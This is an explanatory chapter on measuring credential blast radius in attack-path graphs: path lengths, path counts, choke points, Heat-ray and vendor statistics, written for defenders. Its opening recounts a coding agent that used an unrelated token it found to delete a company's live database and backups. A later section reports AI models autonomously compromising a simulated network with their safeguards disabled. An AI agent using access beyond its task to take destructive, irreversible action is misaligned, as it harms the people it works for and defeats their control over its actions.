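Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes an AI agent that deleted a company's live database in nine seconds with a credential that also reached the backups. The company was PocketOS, which makes reservation and customer-management software for car-rental firms. Jarmak relied on a later forum post. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

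Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work on a test copy of the company's systems when it ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. According to Crane, the agent found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete the volume that held the live database. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so one request deleted both.

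Crane first restored a three-month-old copy, so rental firms had no records of customers arriving to collect cars. Railway then recovered the data. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps off-site copies in case of disasters. Tom's Hardware also reported that PocketOS got its data back, so Jarmak's statement that the backups were unrecoverable is out of date.

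Crane and Railway disagree about why the token had so much access. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to a workspace or a single project, but concedes that it didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, an accurate graph would have had arrows from the token to the domain settings, the live database and its backups, while a graph based on the token's intended purpose would have had only the first. To list the token among the agent's starting credentials, the company would also have needed to know that the agent could find it.

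The token apparently couldn't reach the off-site copies, and without them the loss would have been permanent. BR(s) doesn't account for these copies because it adds up only what an intruder can reach, but the harm from a deletion also depends on which copies the intruder can't reach.

### Reading, altering and destroying

The example company weights its customer database and its backups at 10 each, as though they were independent. An intruder who has read the customer records in one gains little by opening the other. Deleting one copy causes a temporary outage, but deleting both may put the company out of business. Suppose a leak of customer records does 10 units of harm, an outage does 1 and permanent loss does 30.

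| What the credential allows | Weighted sum | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read the database | 10 | 10 |
| Read the database and the backups | 20 | 10 |
| Delete the database | 10 | 1 |
| Delete the database and the backups | 20 | 30 |

The weighted sum is too high for reading both copies and for deleting one, and too low for deleting both. No two fixed weights can correct all of these rows, so the company needs a separate score for each kind of access. The read score should count the customer records once, however many copies an intruder can open. The destruction score should count a permanent loss only when the intruder can delete every copy.

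Altering data can do more harm than deleting it. A thief who uses H's credential to delete the payroll records may only delay everyone's wages, but one who uses it to change the bank account numbers can steal the wages. Backups help only if somebody notices the change while an unaltered copy still exists.

Separate scores also help in deciding what to restrict. Jarmak recommends read-only access as the default for agents but points out that it doesn't prevent disclosure, since an agent can reveal anything it can read. Jarmak also cites a practitioner who used agents for a year and reported that very narrow permissions left the agents working from incomplete information, while broad ones let small mistakes cause serious damage. An agent that investigates failed software releases, for example, might need to read a lot of system logs but not to delete anything.

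Some safeguards reduce harm without changing what a credential can reach. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, and after the incident Railway extended this to deletions requested with a token. A token like Crane's could still request deletion of the same volume, so its BR(s) would be unchanged, but the owner would have 48 hours to undo it.

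## Path length and the number of paths

Exposure and blast radius depend only on whether a path exists. In the example company, the deployment account is one step from the identity administrator and each employee is four steps away, yet each adds one to the exposure count. Path length distinguishes these cases, on the theory that an intruder is less likely to complete a longer path. Counting the paths also shows how many different routes the intruder could try.

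The shortest path length d(s, t) is the smallest number of arrows on any path from s to t. One backward search from T gives this length for every account.

| Account | Shortest length to T | Distinct paths to T |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| M | 2 | 2 |
| A | 3 | 2 |
| U1 to U5 | 4 each | 2 each |
| H | no path | 0 |

A security team can average these lengths over E, the set of accounts with a path to T:

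mean shortest length = Σ d(s, T) ÷ |E|, summed over every s in E

In the example, the average path length is (1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 5 × 4) ÷ 9 = 28/9, or about 3.1. This excludes H, which has no path.

The number of distinct paths is the number of routes that visit no node twice. The example graph has no loops, so the paths can be counted by working backward from T, giving each account the sum of the counts for the accounts its arrows lead to. A and each employee have two paths, both through M. The total is 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 10 = 16.

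Real directories contain loops, so this shortcut doesn't work for them. The number of paths can also be enormous. A chain of twenty stages with two alternatives at each stage has over a million paths from one end to the other.

### The case for measuring length

The argument that longer paths are safer runs as follows:

- Each step costs the intruder effort, whether in time, skill or money.
- Each step may fail or alert the defenders.
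- An intruder who must take more steps therefore spends more and is less likely to succeed.

Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, built their measures on effort. They monitored a Unix system in 1995 and 1996, and the work reached a journal in 1999. Their "privilege graph" is an ancestor of the attack-path graph, with an arrow wherever someone holding one set of privileges has a method of obtaining another. Each arrow has a success rate λ. The probability that the attack succeeds before the attacker has spent an amount of effort e is

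P(e) = 1 − exp(−λe)

so the average effort for the step is 1/λ. They sorted attacks into four levels, with average efforts of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units, and admitted that the levels were rather arbitrary. The average effort for a single path is the sum of the efforts for its steps.

*Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) bases its model on the risk of failure. It says that following the shortest path means "less time spent on the attack and less chance of failure". In the model, an intruder starts from a randomly chosen entry account and takes the shortest path to the top administrator. A path of x steps succeeds with probability 0.95^x, as if each step failed one time in twenty. The defender can block a limited number of arrows in the graph and tries to minimize the intruder's average chance of success.

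With these numbers, an employee's four-step path to T succeeds 81% of the time. Removing M → D forces the intruder through the build agent, which adds a fifth step and lowers the chance to 77%. An extra step protects very little when each step is that reliable. Guo and colleagues chose 0.95 for illustration, and their method works with any function that falls as paths get longer, so the value of an extra step depends on an estimate of how often each step succeeds.

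There may also be little room to make the paths longer. Guo and colleagues expect the routes in a corporate directory to be short, with only a few steps between an intern's account and the chief executive's, though in later work they call this an unproven observation. They used computer-generated directories because companies treat their real graphs as sensitive.

### Does the intruder know the shortest path?

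Ortalo and colleagues doubted that attackers would take the shortest path, because finding it would require a map of the whole graph. They reasoned that only someone who already had all the privileges in the graph could draw that map.

BloodHound has weakened that objection. Guo and colleagues point out that intruders used to explore a network aimlessly, hoping to find a way to gain higher privileges, but a scanning program can now collect the graph's arrows for them.

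An attacker who knows the shortest path might still take a longer one. Idika and Bhargava (2012), in *Extending Attack Graph-Based Security Metrics and Aggregating Their Application*, suggest that an attacker may expect defenders to watch the shortest path most closely, or may know Windows well and Linux badly and take a longer path to avoid the Linux machines. The length of the shortest path is therefore best understood as the fewest steps that could be enough.

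### Counting steps and weighting them

Counting steps treats every step as equally hard, but some take no work, such as following the arrow from a member to a group. Ortalo and colleagues labelled such arrows "instantaneous".

A company can therefore lengthen its paths by reorganising its groups. Suppose the example company creates a group called Deployers, moves D's right to run software on the administrator's server to the group, and makes D the group's only member. Every path to T becomes one step longer and the mean shortest length rises from 3.1 to 4.1, but an intruder has no more work to do than before.

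Weighting is the obvious remedy. In Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, each arrow has its own failure rate f, and the intruder takes the path with the highest chance of success. That chance is the product of (1 − f) over the path's steps. Shortest-path algorithms add lengths, so the model gives each arrow a length of

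−ln(1 − f)

Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the smallest total is most likely to succeed. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method, finds this path.

A path with fewer steps can have a greater weighted length than a path with more steps. Suppose the developer keeps the deployment account's key on a hardware device, so that M → D succeeds 30% of the time, while every other step succeeds 90% of the time.

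| Path from an employee | Steps | Chance of success | Weighted length |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 → A → M → D → T | 4 | 22% | 1.52 |
| U1 → A → M → B → D → T | 5 | 59% | 0.53 |

The path with more steps is almost three times as likely to succeed. The best repair also depends on the measure. Removing M → D is better by path length because it makes the shortest path one step longer, but it leaves open the intruder's best route, which has a 59% chance of success. Removing M → B is better by likelihood of success because it cuts the intruder's best chance to 22%, though the shortest path stays the same length.

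Idika and Bhargava preferred to count exploits because they considered it infeasible to obtain realistic probabilities of success. They also pointed out that published severity ratings only rank weaknesses, so adding or multiplying the ratings isn't meaningful. A count gives the minimum number of exploits an attacker must carry out, however hard each one is, but comparing two paths by their counts gives every step the same weight. That is also an estimate, and often a bad one. Guo and colleagues used just two failure rates in their experiments, one high and one low. A security team could probably defend a scale that coarse, and it would be enough to distinguish the two paths in the table.

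### Averages that worsen as safety improves

An average can move in the wrong direction even when the weights are accurate. The next table shows the example graph with every arrow counted as one step. The last column averages 0.95^x over all ten ordinary accounts, counting any account with no path as zero.

| Change | Exposure | Mean shortest length | Distinct paths | Average chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
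| None | 90% | 3.1 | 16 | 77% |
| Remove A → M | 30% | 1.7 | 4 | 28% |
| Remove M → B | 90% | 3.1 | 9 | 77% |
| Remove M → D | 90% | 3.9 | 9 | 74% |
| Remove D → T | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0% |

Removing A → M cuts off the support agent and all five employees. Exposure falls from 90% to 30%, but the mean shortest length also falls, from 3.1 to 1.7, which would normally indicate that the company had become easier to attack. The mean fell because the six accounts that lost their paths were the ones furthest from T. It now covers only M, B and D, whose distances haven't changed.

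The opposite error is just as easy to make. Adding the 90 dormant accounts that are allowed to invoke the support agent, which raised exposure to 99%, also raises the mean path length from 3.1 to 3.9, because each account is four steps from T.

The average chance of success avoids both errors because an account with no path stays in the calculation as a zero. Removing A → M lowers the average from 77% to 28%, and adding the dormant accounts raises it to 81%. A team that reports a mean length should at least put the exposure count beside it, so that readers can see when the set of accounts being averaged has changed.

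### Path counts over thirteen months

Removing M → B cuts the number of paths from 16 to 9, but exposure is still 90% and every account is as close to T as before. Someone who saw only the path count might think the company had fixed nearly half of its problem.

Closing the route has some value, because an intruder who fails on one route might try the other. But estimating that value from the number of paths is risky. In *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks*, Homer objects to formulas that treat paths as independent, since paths in graphs of production systems usually share steps. In the example, an employee's two routes to T differ only between M and D. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the routes have chances of 66% and 59%. If the routes were independent, an intruder who tried both would have an 86% chance of reaching T. The correct figure is 72%, because both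 routes need U1 → A, A → M and D → T to succeed. Closing the route through B lowers the chance from 72% to 66%, while the path count falls by 44%.

Ortalo and colleagues compared these measures on a real system with about 700 users and more than a hundred workstations. They recorded its privilege graph every day for 13 months without asking anyone to fix what they found. The two targets were the superuser account, which can do anything on a Unix system, and the administrators' group.

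In August 1995, one user left an important settings file open to changes by others, which gave nearly six hundred people a means of attack. The number of paths to the administrators' group rose by 3,445, so the path count was a useful alarm. In March 1996, several direct attacks on the superuser became possible for everyone on the system, and the estimated effort to reach the superuser fell by 98%. The number of paths to the superuser didn't change, because some older routes closed at about the same time. A team that watched only the path count would have missed one of the worst days of the experiment.

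The length of the shortest path, weighted by effort, dropped sharply in March. But it changed only three times during the experiment, counting both targets, and Ortalo and colleagues judged it too static for routine monitoring. They thought the weaknesses that made up the shortest path were more informative than its length.

They also calculated the average effort for two kinds of attacker who don't know the map: those who can go back to any untried attack, and those who never turn back. Suppose M → D takes an average of 10 units of effort and is the developer account's only way to D. A second route is then added through B, with an average of 10 units to capture the build agent and 1,000 to get from there to D. Half of the attackers who never turn back will go through B and face the 1,000-unit step. This raises the average for all attackers of that kind from 10 to 505, even though the original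 route is no harder. Attackers who can go back need an average of 9.95 units, slightly less than before.

In the experiment, the open settings file added 3,445 paths. These were longer than the existing paths, so the average effort for attackers who never turn back more than doubled, making the system look safer. The measure for attackers who can go back consistently gave more sensible results, but the computer couldn't calculate it when there were too many paths, including on the day these were added.

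### Attempts to repair the measures

Idika and Bhargava use two invented networks to show what the shortest and mean path lengths leave out. One network has seven separate one-step attacks on the target. The other has only one, and all its other paths are longer. The shortest path length is 1 in both networks. If defenders block six of the seven attacks in the first network, its mean path length is still 1.

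Idika and Bhargava divide the mean length of all paths by the number of paths, and a higher score counts as safer. This corrects the example company's problem with A → M. The 16 original paths have a mean length of 3.75, for a score of 0.23, and the four that remain after the removal have a mean length of 2, for a score of 0.5. But the formula can fail badly elsewhere. A network with a single one-step path scores 1 and a network with ten nine-step paths scores 0.9, so the network that an intruder can take in one step counts as safer.

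Idika and Bhargava compare two networks on shortest path length, number of paths and the new adjusted mean. If all three matter equally, the network that does better on most of them wins. The one-step network still wins on two of the three, with fewer paths and a higher adjusted mean. They tested the procedure on randomly generated sets of path lengths and reported how often it reached a verdict, but this doesn't show how often the verdict was right.

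### When software takes the steps

All these measures assume that each step takes the intruder some effort, and Ortalo and colleagues' idea of effort already included the attacker's tools and computing power. AI systems that can carry out a whole intrusion have changed how much effort a step takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results from the institute's hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted route. The two models, both from OpenAI, took over the network without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't describe what the public versions will do.

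*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429. For comparison, the AI Security Institute estimated that a person would take 20 hours to complete an older 32-step exercise on a network with much weaker defences.

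Each step still takes effort, but that effort may now cost too little to protect much. If doubling the length of the route doubled the median bill, the intruder would pay $336. The older model's failures suggest that the difficulty of the steps now matters more than their number. One step that no available model can complete protects a company better than ten that a model can, which is another reason to weight steps instead of counting them. The weights will go out of date quickly, since the median cost fell by about 60% from one Astra model to the next.

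The exercise provides no evidence about detection. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start. On a monitored network, each additional step might raise an alarm, and 15 hours could be long enough for someone to respond. Detection also determines how much a failed step matters. The models by Guo and colleagues multiply the chances of success along a path, which assumes that one failure ends the attack. In Ortalo and colleagues' model, the attacker keeps trying and eventually succeeds. Their model is more realistic for an intruder with cheap software, unless somebody notices the failures.

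Faster software can't shorten every delay, because some steps depend on an employee doing something, such as signing in to a particular machine. Ortalo and colleagues included that waiting time in their estimates of effort. Ngo models a directory whose login arrows appear and disappear, with an intruder who takes whichever path reaches the target earliest, and looks for where decoys would give defenders the most time to respond. The path with the fewest steps may not be the one that gets there earliest. If the payroll manager signs in to the technician's laptop once a month, the three-step path from the technician to payroll can take weeks, however easy each step has become.

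## Choke points: how many paths run through the same few places

A choke point is a node or arrow that many attack paths pass through. Closing one can cut off many accounts with a single change, so security teams look for choke points when they can't fix everything. But people use the term for several measurements, which can lead to different repairs.

### Four measurements

- A node may lie on every path from a given start to the target. An intruder who starts with U1's password must go through A, M and D to reach T. D lies on every path to T for all nine exposed accounts, counting D itself.
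- A smallest cut is the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no path from the chosen starts to the target. For the nine exposed accounts it is the single arrow D → T.
- An exposed account depends on an arrow or node if all its paths to the target cross it. Six of the nine exposed accounts (67%) depend on A → M.
- Some share of all the paths crosses each arrow or node. For A → M it is 12 of the 16 paths, or 75%.

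The size of the smallest cut also equals the largest number of paths that share no arrows. Every path to T uses D → T, so that number is one. From M to D, it is two (M → D and M → B → D).

The next table also shows how many exposed accounts can use each arrow on the way to T, whether or not they have another route.

| Arrow | Accounts that can use it | Accounts that depend on it | Paths that cross it |
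|---|---|---|---|
| D → T | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 16 of 16 |
| A → M | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 12 of 16 |
| B → D | 8 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 8 of 16 |
| M → D | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 16 |
| M → B | 7 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 7 of 16 |
| U1 → A | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 2 of 16 |

Only the number of accounts that depend on an arrow measures how far exposure would fall if the company removed it. A team that ranked repairs by path count would start with M → D, which carries 44% of the paths, although removing it protects no one. Removing U1 → A, which carries only 13%, would protect one employee's account.

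Several tools use counts with this weakness. According to Ngo, the free programs GoodHound and PlumHound count how many shortest paths cross each arrow. In the example, M → D is on seven of the nine shortest paths to T, so it would rank near the top. BloodHound Enterprise grades openings into tier zero by the table's first count. According to SpecterOps, the product's choke point view shows the number of exposed principals for each category of finding.

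This works well for the original graph because D → T is the only way into T. Suppose the developer can also log in to the identity administrator's server, which adds the arrow M → T. All nine accounts can still use D → T, so its grade doesn't change. But removing it now protects only B and D, because the other seven can go through M → T. Removing M → T alone protects no accounts, so the company has to remove both arrows. A team that removed only D → T would expect exposure to fall from 90% to zero, but it would fall only to 70%.

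The reliable test of how many accounts depend on an arrow is to delete it from a copy of the graph, repeat the backward search from the target, and count the accounts that have lost their path. Doing this for millions of arrows would take a long time. Zhang, Ward and Nguyen, in *Practical Anytime Algorithms for Judicious Partitioning of Active Directory Attack Graphs* (2024), shorten the work by using the fact that if an account depends on an arrow, that arrow lies on all of the account's paths, including its shortest one. One backward search finds a shortest path for every account, so only the arrows on those paths, at most one per node, need testing.

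### Concentration

A security team usually has time for only a few changes. Concentration measures how much the best few would achieve. Let E be the set of exposed accounts, and let E(F) be the set of those that still have a path after the company removes a set of arrows F.

concentration(k) = the largest value of (|E| − |E(F)|) ÷ |E| for any set F of k removable arrows

The number of arrows a team can block, k, depends on how much time it has. In an example from Guo and colleagues, an administrator needs an hour to check and block each arrow and has one eight-hour day, so k = 8. Zhang and colleagues report that reviewing a single removal often takes days or weeks, because the team that runs the systems has to confirm that nothing will break.

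In the example, concentration(1) is 100%, since removing D → T cuts off everyone. But the company may need that arrow, for example if the deployment account installs security updates on the identity administrator's server. The best repair then depends on which other arrows have to stay.

| Arrows that must stay | Best single change | Accounts cut off | Best two changes | Accounts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
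| None | D → T | 9 of 9 | One is enough | 9 of 9 |
| D → T | A → M | 6 of 9 | M → D and B → D | 8 of 9 |
| D → T, B → D | A → M | 6 of 9 | M → D and M → B | 7 of 9 |
| D → T, B → D, M → B | A → M | 6 of 9 | No pair does better | 6 of 9 |

If the company is unwilling to remove D → T, the best single change is to remove A → M, which leaves exposure at 30%. Concentration(1) then falls from 100% to 67%, even though the graph is the same. A concentration figure therefore means little without a list of the arrows treated as removable.

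The second row also shows why the best changes are hard to find. The best pair of removals, M → D and B → D, doesn't include the best single removal, A → M. Removing only M → D protects no accounts and removing only B → D protects one, but removing both protects eight. A team that made the best available change each time would remove A → M, then B → D, and protect seven.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Their proof uses accounts that each have two routes to the target. Closing only one leaves the account able to reach the target, so the value of each closure depends on which others the defender makes. Choosing the best k closures is then equivalent to a hard problem about networks: picking k points so that as many links as possible have both ends among them.

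The paper's own algorithm starts with a short list of candidate arrows and finds the best removals among them. It then looks for paths that survive, adds arrows from those paths to the list, and repeats. A team can stop it at any time and use the best answer so far. The paper reports that the algorithm finds optimal answers within minutes on large graphs, while a standard alternative was still about ten times worse after an hour.

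Where the company draws the boundary of tier zero also affects concentration. Moving D into tier zero barely changes exposure, but the smallest cut grows from one arrow to two, M → D and B → D, and concentration(1) drops to 75%. The repair looks harder because D's control over the identity administrator no longer counts as an attack path, so the company has to cut the arrows that lead to D instead.

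### Heat-ray

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), the origin of the term "identity snowball attack", tested how much a limited number of changes could achieve in a large, unnamed organisation. It used data collected over eight and a half days in March 2007. The graph had 351,919 nodes: 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups. Of its 4.5 million arrows, 3.7 million recorded group membership, and the rest recorded logins and administrative rights over machines.

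The study has no tier zero. Dunagan and colleagues argued that a large organisation can't accept losing thousands of ordinary desktops either, so they measured blast radius by counting the machines from which an intruder could take over more than 1,000 others. In a random sample of 1,000 machines that somebody had logged in to during the period, 981 gave an intruder that much reach. They didn't publish how far beyond 1,000 it went, for confidentiality.

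Dunagan and colleagues built the graph on the assumption that people would keep logging in to the same machines, so an intruder could wait for any login from the period to happen again. They also tried the opposite assumption, that credentials disappear from a machine immediately after each login and no login recurs. Even then, an intruder starting from the median machine in a smaller sample could take over more than 700 others within a day and more than 1,000 within four days.

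#### Finding the cut

A smallest cut needs a start and a target, but in this study any machine could be either. The smallest cut between two machines may also just isolate one of them, which is cheap and protects almost nothing else. Heat-ray, the program that the researchers built, therefore looks for a sparsest cut. This compares the cost of the removed arrows with the number of pairs of machines that the removal separates:

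cost of the removed arrows ÷ number of pairs separated

A lower ratio means a better cut. Splitting the organisation into two halves separates far more pairs than isolating one machine does, so if only a few arrows join the halves, those are the ones to remove.

Finding the exact answer would take too long, so Heat-ray approximates it. It randomly selects up to 1,000 nodes, follows the shortest paths forward and backward from each, and counts how many of these paths cross each arrow. The calculation takes just under a minute. The count resembles the last column of the first table and has the same weakness, since intruders may be able to go around a busy arrow. Repeating the process helps because once an administrator has removed that arrow, the shortest paths in the next round have to use the detour, which raises the counts for the arrows on it.

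#### Learning from refusals

A program that keeps suggesting impossible changes wastes an administrator's time. Every arrow in Heat-ray starts with a cost of 1. In each round, an administrator can mark a suggested arrow "cut" or "keep", or give no opinion. Heat-ray treats "keep" as evidence that the cost of removing the arrow is greater than the benefit, and "cut" as evidence of the reverse.

It then estimates the costs of all the other arrows from twelve numbers that describe each one, such as how many accounts and machines lead into its starting point. For example, if an administrator keeps refusing to remove individual people's rights over their own machines, similar suggestions get higher costs and drop down the list. The estimates were wrong for about a fifth of the decisions that Heat-ray hadn't learned from.

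Each round offered 900 suggestions, most of them for groups of arrows that shared a start or end, such as all the machines on which one group has administrative rights. Over ten rounds, the researchers reviewed 9,000 suggestions and accepted 1,745. This took less than three hours, including under half an hour waiting for the program.

#### Results

After the first round, the number of sampled machines from which an intruder could reach more than 1,000 others had fallen from 981 to 453. The paper lists only 78 changes for that round. Nine took administrative rights away from very large groups, some with thousands of members. The other 69 dealt with automated scripts that logged in to many machines with a powerful account, much as Riley's software installation did. An administrator can rewrite such a script to use a temporary account on each machine, so the powerful account's credential is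 never on that machine. In the one case the researchers checked, this took fewer than 20 lines of new code.

Progress slowed after the second round. From the third round on, most of the accepted changes restricted where powerful accounts could log in, and each round included more than 200 of these. After ten rounds, 41 machines remained, a fall of 96%. Dunagan and colleagues doubted that the number could reach zero, because people with important administrative duties have to log in somewhere. (The breakdown by type adds up to 2,217 changes, not 1,745, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

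The Heat-ray paper compares its method with simpler rules that an administrator might use. The first rule, taking administrative rights away from the largest groups, had little effect because only 2.4% of the 3,000 largest groups had such rights anywhere. The other rules did better.

| Method | Machines, out of 1,000, that can reach over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Restrict powerful accounts to one machine each | 776 |
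| Remove rights from groups with many members and many machines | 503 |
| Both rules together | 240 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

The rule that left 503 machines removed rights from 167 groups, slightly more than the 160 in Heat-ray's breakdown. It did worse than Heat-ray partly because it didn't change the scripts and logins. The fairest comparison is therefore with the two rules combined, which covered both groups and logins. Heat-ray still left only about a sixth as many machines as they did.

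Most of this advantage seems to have come from the graph calculation rather than the learning. With the learning switched off, Heat-ray left only 2.6% more machines in the first two rounds, when the important changes were obvious. The gap averaged 21% over the next six rounds and narrowed to 7% in the last two.

The results come from one organisation in 2007. The researchers calculated the fall from 981 to 41 on the graph and didn't test it against intruders. They worked with the organisation's administrators to draw up guidelines on which changes were acceptable, then applied the guidelines themselves instead of having administrators rule on all 9,000 suggestions. Under one guideline, they assumed that any account logging in to more than ten machines was running a script. Where that was wrong, a change they counted as harmless might have stopped somebody from working. The organisation did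 fix some of the problems the study found.

### When an administrator can refuse

An administrator may refuse any number of Heat-ray's suggestions, so it can finish with paths still open. Ngo's thesis includes two newer methods that handle refusals differently.

The first method, which Ngo presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, shows the administrator a whole path, and the administrator chooses one arrow to remove. This repeats with another path until none remain or the number of questions reaches a limit. An administrator who sees U1 → A → M → D → T and needs to keep D → T can remove A → M instead. Every answer breaks at least one path, so the method always succeeds if the limit is high enough.

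That guarantee rests on a strong assumption, that the administrator can give up at least one arrow on every path. If the deployment account is one of the starting points, its path to T has only one arrow, and an administrator who needs that arrow has no acceptable answer. Real companies will also have longer paths on which every arrow is needed.

Ngo tested the method on computer-generated networks and on a real organisation's directory with 125,444 nodes and 1.2 million arrows, treating the lowest tier as one starting point and tier zero as one target. The smallest cut contained eight arrows. The best version used an average of 17.5 questions when limited to 20, and about 18.6 when limited to 30. The first figure is lower partly because runs stop when they reach the limit. In both cases, the administrator had to remove about twice as many arrows as the smallest cut contains, because the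 arrow chosen from a path is often not part of that cut.

Choosing the paths more cleverly made little difference on the real network. The six versions that Ngo compared averaged between 17.5 and 18.0 questions with the lower limit, and one of the simplest, which considers only shortest paths, did almost as well as the best. The paths averaged fewer than three arrows, so each question was quick to read.

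Ngo also compared the method with an earlier one that asks about removing one arrow at a time. In 512 trials on each of three generated networks, with up to ten questions, the path method closed every route in 459 to 504 trials per network, and the earlier method did so in 96 to 144. Much of that gap comes from the earlier method's rules, which let an administrator reject every proposed removal on a path.

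The second method does allow this. The administrator decides whether to remove one arrow, and the method applies that decision to every arrow with the same recorded features, such as the type of permission and whether the account is inactive. If the administrator agrees to remove an arrow, the method also removes any arrow with all of the same risky features plus others. It stops when the approved removals form a cut or when the refusals force a path to stay open.

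Between one chosen start and one chosen target in a real university directory, this took an average of 4.5 questions, compared with 6.0 for a simple rule. The average covers both endings, so it doesn't show how often the administrator could close every path. Letting one answer decide so many cases can also remove access that is still needed. Suppose the example company's graph describes M → D and B → D both as the use of a deployment key. An administrator who agrees to take the key from the developer would then also take it from the build agent, and the company could no longer release software. Heat-ray avoided this risk because it used past answers to reorder its suggestions, but a person still had to approve each group of changes.

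Ngo simulated the administrators in both sets of tests. In the first set, they picked arrows at random, with some arrows more likely than others, and in the second they followed a hidden scoring formula. The results therefore show how many questions the methods need if administrators behave like the simulated ones, but not whether real administrators would give those answers or whether the removals would interrupt anyone's work.

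### Vendors' figures

Companies that sell attack-path software often say that choke points are rare. XM Cyber's *Navigating the Paths of Risk* (2024) puts about 2% of "exposures" on choke points, or 1.5% in its latest data. An exposure here is a technique paired with something an attacker could use it on, so these figures aren't shares of accounts. The data come from hundreds of thousands of assessments on XM Cyber's own platform in 2023, which found more than 40 million exposures. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed the data for XM Cyber.

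The previous edition, Cyentia Institute's *Navigating the Paths of Risk* (2023), also reported 2%, based on more than 60 million exposures found in 2022. Cyentia's *Visualizing the Value of Attack Path Choke Points for Prioritization* puts this at about 200 of the 11,000 exposures in a typical organisation.

XM Cyber defines a choke point as "a key entity where multiple attack paths converge before reaching critical assets". The definition sets no threshold for "key" or "multiple", so it could cover A, M, B and D, four of the example company's ten ordinary accounts. It also doesn't require other accounts to depend on the choke point, so B would qualify even though no other account needs B to reach T. XM Cyber sometimes describes the same 2% as including exposures that affect critical assets directly.

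XM Cyber concludes that concentrating on the 2% of exposures at choke points offers a "98% reduction in effort for maximum risk reduction efficacy", but its percentages don't establish that. Another 74% of exposures are dead ends, which lie on no path to a critical asset. The remaining quarter or so lie on such a path but aren't at choke points, and some of them may give attackers alternative routes that stay open after an organisation fixes the 2%. To support its claim, XM Cyber would need to show how many critical assets attackers could still reach after those fixes, as Heat-ray did for one organisation with its before-and-after counts.

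XM Cyber's more useful figure is that about one in five choke points exposes at least 10% of an organisation's critical assets, so most expose less than that. The proportion of choke points was at least 20 times as high in organisations with the worst security scores as in those with the best. Some of that difference probably comes from how the scores are calculated, since they depend on the number and complexity of paths to critical assets.

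### An easy repair or a single point of failure

High concentration helps a team that can make the repair, because one change can cut many paths. Suppose that in a second company, nine of the ten ordinary accounts each have an arrow straight to T and no arrows to one another. Both companies have 90% exposure. The example company can bring it to zero by removing D → T, while the second company has to make nine changes, each of which protects one account.

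The same structure makes the first company more fragile. If an administrator later restores D → T by mistake, nine accounts regain a path to T, while a similar mistake in the second company restores a path for only one. The first company would need to keep checking that the arrow hasn't come back.

If D → T has to stay, the company can guard the deployment account, for instance by keeping its key on a hardware device and setting an alarm on its use. D is the best place for an alarm because every path to T runs through it. Ngo also suggests decoys and monitoring where a company can't remove an arrow. But guarding D leaves all the other routes dependent on one safeguard. If defenders respond to an alarm by suspending D, they block every path to T but also stop the company from releasing software, perhaps including the fix for whatever let the intruder in.

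Low concentration is ambiguous too, because it may mean that a company has hundreds of independent problems or that it has already made the easy repairs. In the Heat-ray study, 78 changes in the first round removed more than half of the dangerous starting points, and later rounds with three times as many changes achieved much less. The organisation's graph was far safer by then, but a team looking only at how much the next few changes would achieve might have thought it was getting worse.

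## Distance between the resources a credential reaches

A stolen credential that opens two databases in one department can do different harm from one that opens a database in each of two departments, even if all four databases are equally valuable. Counts and weighted sums give both credentials the same score. Under an alternative definition, blast radius is how far apart an account's permissions are in the organisation's structure, regardless of how much the account can reach.

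*Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces* (Parisel, 2025) defines a distance between the resources a credential reaches in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The calculation uses the permissions administrators have granted to an account, including those from its groups, but doesn't follow attack paths.

### Measuring distance in a tree

An organisation's Azure environment, called a tenant, is arranged like folders on a computer. The root contains management groups, which contain subscriptions, which in turn contain databases and other resources. According to Microsoft's *What are Azure management groups?*, each management group or subscription has exactly one parent, and up to six levels of management groups can sit between the root and the subscriptions.

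Suppose the example company keeps each of its five resources in a separate subscription:

- Root (depth 0)
  - Technology (depth 1)
    - Production (depth 2): customer database and backups (depth 3)
    - Development (depth 2): source code (depth 3)
  - Business (depth 1)
    - Support (depth 2): tickets (depth 3)
    - Human resources (depth 2): payroll (depth 3)

To find the distance between two permissions, take the deepest folder that contains both places where they apply, and call its depth d:

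base distance = 1 ÷ 2^(2d+1)

The customer database and the backups meet in Production, at depth 2, so they are 1/32 apart. The customer database is 1/8 from the source code, which it meets in Technology, and 1/2 from payroll, which it meets only at the root. Moving the meeting point up one level multiplies the distance by four.

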